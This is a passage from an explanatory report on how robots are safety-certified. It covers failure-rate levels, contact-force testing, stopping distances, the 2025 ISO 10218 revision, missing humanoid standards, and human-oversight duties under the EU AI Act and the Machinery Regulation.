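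Investigators could test more fairly whether a signal was visible by showing recordings of the same displays, at their original speed, to people who don't know the outcome. Some of the recordings should come from uneventful operation, so participants can't assume something is about to go wrong. None of the three investigations included such a test, so their conclusions about what people could have noticed are expert judgments.

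## Certification tests and legal duties of human oversight

Before a robot goes on sale, certifiers try to establish what investigators would otherwise work out after an accident. They concentrate on safety functions, such as a speed limit or a protective stop, whose failure would raise the risk of injury. They assess how reliably each function works and, if the robot shares space with people, how hard the robot can hit or squeeze them. Neither assessment depends on anyone noticing a fault, whereas European rules on human oversight center on a person who monitors the machine and steps in.

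### A safety function from sensor to brake

Suppose a robot arm must never move its hand faster than 25 cm/s while someone is within reach. Two encoders measure the angle of each joint. Two processors each calculate the hand's speed from a separate set of encoders, then compare results. If either speed is too high, or if the results disagree, the processors cut the motor torque and the power to the brakes. Springs then close the brakes. The learned policy is not involved in checking the speed or stopping the arm, so this protection works the same way whatever the policy commands.

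ISO 13849-1 grades such functions by how often they are likely to fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves people unprotected. Its five performance levels run from a (the least reliable) to e. The last column applies each range to a fleet of 10,000 robots that work 4,000 hours a year.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Dangerous failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
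| a | 10 to 100 | 400 to 4,000 |
| b | 3 to 10 | 120 to 400 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 40 to 120 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 4 to 40 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 4 |

The failure rates of the parts in a chain add up. If the sensors, the processors and the brakes each fail dangerously 0.4 times per million hours, each part meets level d, but the complete function fails dangerously 1.2 times per million hours and meets only level c.

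Duplicating the parts lowers the rate, provided that somebody finds the first failure before the second occurs. Take a single channel that fails dangerously once in 100 years of continuous operation. Its rate λ is one failure in 876,000 hours, or 1.14 per million, which is level c. With two such channels, a check every T hours and a share β of failures that disable both channels at once, the rate is approximately

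$$\lambda_{both} \approx \lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda$$

The first term comes from independent failures. The probability that a channel fails within an interval T is about λT, so the probability that both fail is (λT)², and dividing by T gives a rate of λ²T. With a yearly check and a β of 2%, the two terms are 0.011 and 0.023 failures per million hours, and their total is well within level e. Shared causes, such as an overheated cabinet, then account for two thirds of the failures. If nobody checks the channels for 20 years, the total rises to about 0.2, which is level d.

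These rates cover only random hardware failures. A programming error or a wrongly entered speed limit affects both channels from the first day. No failure rate describes such errors, so ISO 13849-1 addresses them through rules for design, review and testing. The A330's faulty handling of repeated sensor spikes was an error of this kind.

### What one failure per million hours permits

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, required level d for most safety functions, and a structure in which no single fault disables the function. Level d allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. The fleet in the table works 40 million hours a year, so each safety function could have up to 40 dangerous failures a year across the fleet. With five such functions per robot, the total could reach 200.

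Most of these failures would not injure anyone. A failed speed limit matters only if the robot then tries to move too fast near a person. But if nobody discovers the failure for a week, someone who approaches the robot ten times a day will have approached it 70 times while the limit wasn't working.

A performance level is also a prediction that engineers calculate from component data. By the earlier calculation for robot fleets, four weeks of operating 10,000 robots could test a claimed rate of one failure per million hours, if the owner recorded every failure of a safety function.

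### Measuring how hard a robot hits

A robot's speed limit can be highly reliable but still too high to be safe. To find an acceptable speed, testers measure the force and pressure of contact. They treat a brief bump (transient contact) differently from clamping (quasi-static contact). Sirris, a Belgian technology center, gives the examples of a robot part bumping an operator's arm and a gripper pressing a hand against a tabletop.

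The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 introduced limits for both in 2016. The last column below is a calculation for an arm with an effective mass of 8 kilograms. It uses the earlier two-mass formula for peak force and the specification's values for the mass and stiffness of each body part, and it assumes the body part is free to recoil.

| Body part | Quasi-static limit | Transient limit | Speed that reaches the transient limit |
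|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 N | 280 N | 1.4 m/s |
| Forearm | 160 N | 320 N | 1.3 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 0.85 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 0.7 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | None set | – |

If the hand is resting on a table and cannot recoil, the arm reaches 280 newtons at only 0.36 m/s. The specification sets no transient limit for the face because it treats the whole head as an area the robot should not strike.

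Pressure has separate limits because a small force on a sharp edge can still injure. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force limits for broad or padded surfaces. For example, 100 newtons is below the force limit for a clamped hand, but on a 0.25-square-centimetre edge it produces 400 newtons per square centimetre, above the limit of 260 for the palm.

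RIA, the American robotics association, published a technical report that describes how to test against these limits (RIA, 2018). According to RIA, the pressure values come from controlled studies of how much pain people tolerate, and the force values come from published research on minor injuries. RIA adds that higher values might also avoid pain or injury, so a robot that exceeds a limit will not necessarily hurt someone. The limits also do not give the probability of injury at any particular force.

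The measuring instrument stands in for the body part. A spring and a soft pad reproduce the part's stiffness and damping, a sensor measures the force, and a pressure-sensitive layer shows where the force is concentrated. To imitate a hand that recoils, testers can mount the measuring unit so that it moves, or hold it still and convert the result. ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) covers both methods.

By the two-mass formula, an 8-kilogram arm moving at 1 m/s produces a peak force of about 775 newtons on a fixed instrument but 205 on a free hand. If the tester wrongly assumes that a hand is free when it could be trapped, the converted result will be just over a quarter of the correct force.

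Testers compare the peak force in the first half second with the transient limit, and any force that remains after that with the quasi-static limit. Both Škerlj and Haddadin's fast reflex and the slower standard software would let the force subside within that half second. A contact test could therefore give the two controllers the same result even though one keeps a hand trapped nearly three times as long.

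### Sampling, filtering and the 1 kHz claim

The free previews of RIA's report and ISO's specification do not show whether testers must measure contact force at 1 kHz, as is commonly claimed. The report has a clause on frequency response, and the specification has one on the characteristics of force sensors, but the values are in the paid texts. Anyone who relies on the 1 kHz figure would need to check it there.

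The rate would be sensible. For an impact that lasts 10 milliseconds, with a force that follows half a sine wave, the 1 kHz sample nearest the peak is at most half a millisecond away and no more than about 1% too low. At 200 Hz, the nearest sample can be up to 29% too low. At 100 Hz, the instrument could sample only at the beginning and end of the impact and record almost nothing.

The filter can matter as much as the sampling rate. Averaging the force over 5 milliseconds lowers the peak of this impact by 10%, so a true peak of 310 newtons would be recorded as 279 and fall within the limit for a hand. Averaging over 10 milliseconds lowers the peak by 36%. Two laboratories using different filters could therefore reach opposite results for the same impact, which is a good reason for a standard to specify the filter.

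### What a contact test leaves out

RIA warns against considering a force-limited robot safe "out of the box", because the danger depends on the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. Its report includes guidance on repeating the tests periodically and after repairs or modifications. The tests don't measure the effect of the person's own movement. If the robot and a hand approach each other at equal speeds, the peak force is twice what it would be if the hand were still.

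ISO's specification does not cover friction, shearing or the danger of falling. It applies to industrial and professional service robots but not to consumer or medical ones, although testers may use its methods on those robots if they judge them suitable. A humanoid falling onto a child at home would be outside its scope because it excludes both falls and consumer robots.

Testers can't try every way in which a robot running a learned policy might strike somebody. They can instead identify the worst foreseeable contact and test it at the certified speed limit. If the result is acceptable, slower contacts of the same kind should be too, regardless of why the policy produced them. This is the strongest guarantee that certification offers for behavior nobody can perceive, but it depends on testers having identified the worst contact and on the robot carrying nothing heavier or sharper than what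 they tested.

### Measuring how long a robot takes to stop

For robots that must stop before anyone reaches them, testers measure how long the robot takes to stop after the stop signal and how far it moves in that time, both of which vary with speed and load. *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop*, part of a manual from the Japanese robot maker Epson, plots these measurements against arm speed for several loads, including about a third, two thirds and all of the maximum payload. The graphs apply only to particular acceleration settings, so a user who changes those settings can't rely on the graphs.

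Engineers use the stopping time to decide how far from the robot to place a light curtain or scanner. The usual formula, from the standard ISO 13855, is

$$S = KT + C$$

S is the minimum distance, K is the speed at which a person approaches (1.6 m/s for walking), T is the total time taken to detect the person and stop the robot, and C allows for how far someone can reach before the sensor detects them. If detection takes 0.1 seconds and stopping takes 0.4, a walking person covers 80 centimetres before the robot stops.

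Epson tells users to add 500 milliseconds to the stopping time to allow for a single failure. In this example, that doubles the distance from 80 to 160 centimetres. For the stopping distance, Epson tells users to assume that each axis keeps moving until it hits its mechanical stop. A fence positioned for normal braking could therefore be too close if a part fails, and a supervisor who sees the robot stop successfully every day would have no reason to suspect this.

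### What changed in the 2025 standards

ISO 10218 has one part for robots and another for complete installations. In February 2025, ISO published the third edition of the first part (ISO, 2025) and the second edition of the other. The largest change for people who work beside robots is that the contact limits are now in the main standard. They were previously in a separate technical specification, according to *Cobot Safety*, a guide from the vendor Inmotion. The measurement method also moved into the main standard, in an annex that ISO based on RIA's report.

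The new edition also specifies reliability requirements for individual safety functions in more detail, divides robots into two classes by the danger they pose, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. It treats collaboration as a feature of the application, since the same arm may be safe with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the American adoption of the standard.

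None of this gives certifiers a way to assign a failure rate to a neural network. ISO 13849-1 applies to components whose failures engineers can count, but a neural network's policy can cause harm even when every component works. Manufacturers therefore usually leave the policy uncertified and certify the functions around it, such as speed limits, stops and the sensors that detect people. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) describes an Italian humanoid that combines AI with independent safety-critical control systems. Begg's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (2026) reports that the supply of certified parts for such systems is growing.

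The approach is sound as long as the surrounding functions can make the robot safe without relying on the policy. A humanoid like the one in the Siemens test cell does not meet this condition because it needs its uncertified balance controller to stop safely.

### Humanoids without a finished standard

ISO is preparing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must balance actively. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) summarizes a guide to European compliance covering five ISO documents on humanoids and legged robots. None had been published by September 2026, and ISO 25785-1 had no publication date. The revised ISO 13482, for service robots, was in the final stage of approval. Robotics & Automation News reported in December that international safety standards specifically for humanoids were still in development.

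Companies are not waiting for them. The same article cites a Counterpoint Research projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026. If each worked 4,000 hours a year, a rate of one dangerous failure per million hours would permit 200 such failures a year in each safety function across all of them. Nobody has established even that rate for the balance controller.

Le Fil Robotique also points out that the applicable standard depends on how a company uses the robot. The same humanoid could be subject to one standard on a production line and another as a service robot, although it has the same actuators and can fall in the same ways. A buyer who moves it from the factory floor to the reception desk may have to assess it again.

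Research offers limited help with the missing standards. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer addressed standardization or cybersecurity. It also found that key safety standards were changing more slowly than the technology.

According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028 and invited comments from 25 August to 23 September 2026. The standards would cover testing methods, safety governance and the grading of robots' capabilities, and more than 200 companies would implement them. The draft also proposes a unique identifier for each humanoid, which could help investigators match a machine to its records. The number of standards is a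 poor measure of safety, because one standard for stopping without falling would improve safety more than several on terminology.

### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and to interrupt it so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

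Since July 2026, however, Article 14 has no longer been due to apply directly to AI in most robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act to which only a few of its articles apply, and Article 14 is not among them. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the law moves the protection rather than removing it.

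| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including its own rules on supervision and logs |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 14 for listed high-risk uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 14 for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | Equivalent requirements for high-risk AI in machinery |

The Regulation also replaces the old Machinery Directive on the first date, which a Northern Ireland Assembly document gives. For about 18 months after that date, a factory humanoid will be subject to the Machinery Regulation but not to the future AI requirements. A surgical robot, which falls under medical-device law, will be subject to Article 14 itself.

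The new requirements will cover only AI that counts as high-risk, for instance because it is a safety component. The legal definition of a safety component includes parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure endangers people. A learned balance controller could fall under the second category, because a humanoid that loses its balance can fall on someone. A manufacturer could argue that the controller is only there to make the robot walk, since the amending regulation's introduction describes a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risk and excludes AI that only improves performance or convenience. Treating the controller as a safety component fits the danger much better, but this reading has yet to be tested in court.

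### Supervision and records under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is more concrete. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a remote person. The information must give this supervisor a "complete and accurate view of the operation, movement and safe positioning" of the machine and alert them to current or impending dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive.

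The supervisor may only stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position, and must be able to see its working area, directly or indirectly, to do so. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even while it is carrying out the supervisor's orders.

The Regulation defines the supervisory function as "remote non permanent surveillance", so it doesn't assume that the supervisor watches all the time. It also requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration, and it treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards. These rules fit the results of the experiments on people much better than a duty of constant vigilance would.

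The rules on stopping are harder to apply to a humanoid. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy to its actuators, which would make a balancing robot fall. The Regulation allows the power to stay on if operation requires it, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop must be as quick as possible "without creating additional risks", so a designer could argue that the robot may place its foot on the ground first.

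Machinery manufacturers must also enable a log of interventions and of new versions of safety software, which must remain available for five years after each upload. For machines with "self-evolving" behavior that operate with varying autonomy, they must also enable the control system to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for a year.

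These records would help investigators find out which software was running and why a safety system did or did not stop the robot, but they would be less useful for working out what the actuators did. The Regulation sets no sampling rate and doesn't mention torques or currents. If a force monitor misses an impact, its record may correctly show only that it did not intervene. The records also serve only to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so this provision gives injured people and independent researchers no right to them.

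It is also unclear whether the one-year duty covers a policy that stopped learning before the robot left the factory. A manufacturer could argue that such a policy no longer evolves. That reading would exclude many current robots, because their networks stay fixed between updates, even though their behavior is just as hard to predict from the code as that of robots that keep learning.

### Whether a person can oversee what nobody can perceive

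Article 14 calls for interface tools, allows safeguards that the provider builds into the system, and requires that overseers can do their tasks "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require them to detect every anomaly with their own senses, a standard no fast robot could meet. A monitor that turns an invisible signal into an alarm could therefore be part of compliance. Whether the overseer could then prevent the harm depends on the event.

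| Event | What could inform the supervisor | What the supervisor could do |
|---|---|---|
| A 10-millisecond impact | An alarm, after the force has peaked | Help the person and keep the robot stopped |
| A hand trapped under steady force | A force alarm | Release the hand, if the robot has not done so |
| A motor gradually losing torque | A trend in the residual | Take the robot out of service before it drops a load |
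| Camera images arriving late | A warning based on timestamps | Stop the task, if the robot slows down by itself first |

Human oversight can work well when a motor slowly weakens, because the supervisor has hours or days to respond. For an impact, only an automatic limit can meet the duty, with a person who sets the limit, checks that it works and responds afterwards. Calling this human oversight stretches the term, but an automatic limit protects people better than a stop button that nobody could press in time.

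The Machinery Regulation forbids overloading the operator with information, so a manufacturer cannot simply display every motor command. The manufacturer has to select and summarize the data, and the supervisor then depends on that selection. If the monitor misses a fault, the supervisor will see a normal display.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that this requirement would be hard to enforce and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness also helps little when people cannot perceive the signal, because a supervisor may know that the force monitor can fail but have no other source to check it against.

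Regulators also need a way to decide whether oversight is effective, a term that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies as hard to define. The stopping experiments suggest that an assessor could test this directly by introducing faults without warning and counting how many the supervisor handles in time. The supervisor would have to handle 29 out of 29 faults in time to show, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 90%.

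A test with a realistic fault rate would take a long time. If one movement in 10,000 is faulty and each movement lasts 30 seconds, presenting 29 faults would take about 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Assessors would almost certainly make faults more frequent, which would make them easier to catch, so the result would be an upper estimate of how well the supervisor performs in service. That result would still be better evidence than a document stating that somebody has access to a stop button.

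### Binding rules or voluntary standards

Le Fil Robotique reports that Peggy Johnson, the chief executive of Agility Robotics, has urged American policymakers to favor voluntary standards and industry-led safety frameworks over binding regulation. Her proposal would build on existing work at ISO, the American standards institute NIST and the standards body ASTM. Agility sells a humanoid robot called Digit to warehouses and factories, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

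Lawmakers have good technical reasons to be cautious about detailed laws. A rule that every robot must lose power in an emergency would be sensible for an arm but dangerous for a humanoid. Engineers can revise a standard when they discover such a problem, whereas amending a law may take years. Overlapping laws also cost money without necessarily adding protection. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament cited this concern when it approved the 2026 changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, explains that manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate AI Act assessment for a safety component in addition to the assessment of the whole machine.

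European law already relies on voluntary standards. The legislation sets binding goals, and a harmonized standard offers one way to meet them. The Slovak standards office's *STN EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025) describes the robot standard as one voluntary means of complying with the Machinery Directive. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, authorities presume that a robot that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another method but then has to show that it is adequate. The Machinery Directive expires in January 2027, so manufacturers need to check whether the standard also carries this presumption under the new Regulation.

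This arrangement works badly when the standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management. Legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly for this reason. Supporters of voluntary standards can cite the delay as evidence that the law came too soon, but the delay also suggests that industry-led committees can be slow, as do the missing humanoid standards.

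Common rules also help buyers and careful manufacturers. If every company chooses its own force limit, filter and definition of a dangerous failure, nobody can compare robots from different companies, and the company with the strictest test appears to have the worst machine. A shared test method solves much of this problem even if it is voluntary, because customers and insurers can insist on it.

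Voluntary standards are much weaker where safety depends on a company disclosing its own failures, because a company that reported every dangerous failure would look less safe than a competitor that reported none. Binding rules are hardest to replace in such cases. According to California's motor vehicle department, Cruise did not disclose its own failures. The requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028 have to reflect the AI Act's articles on automatic logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.
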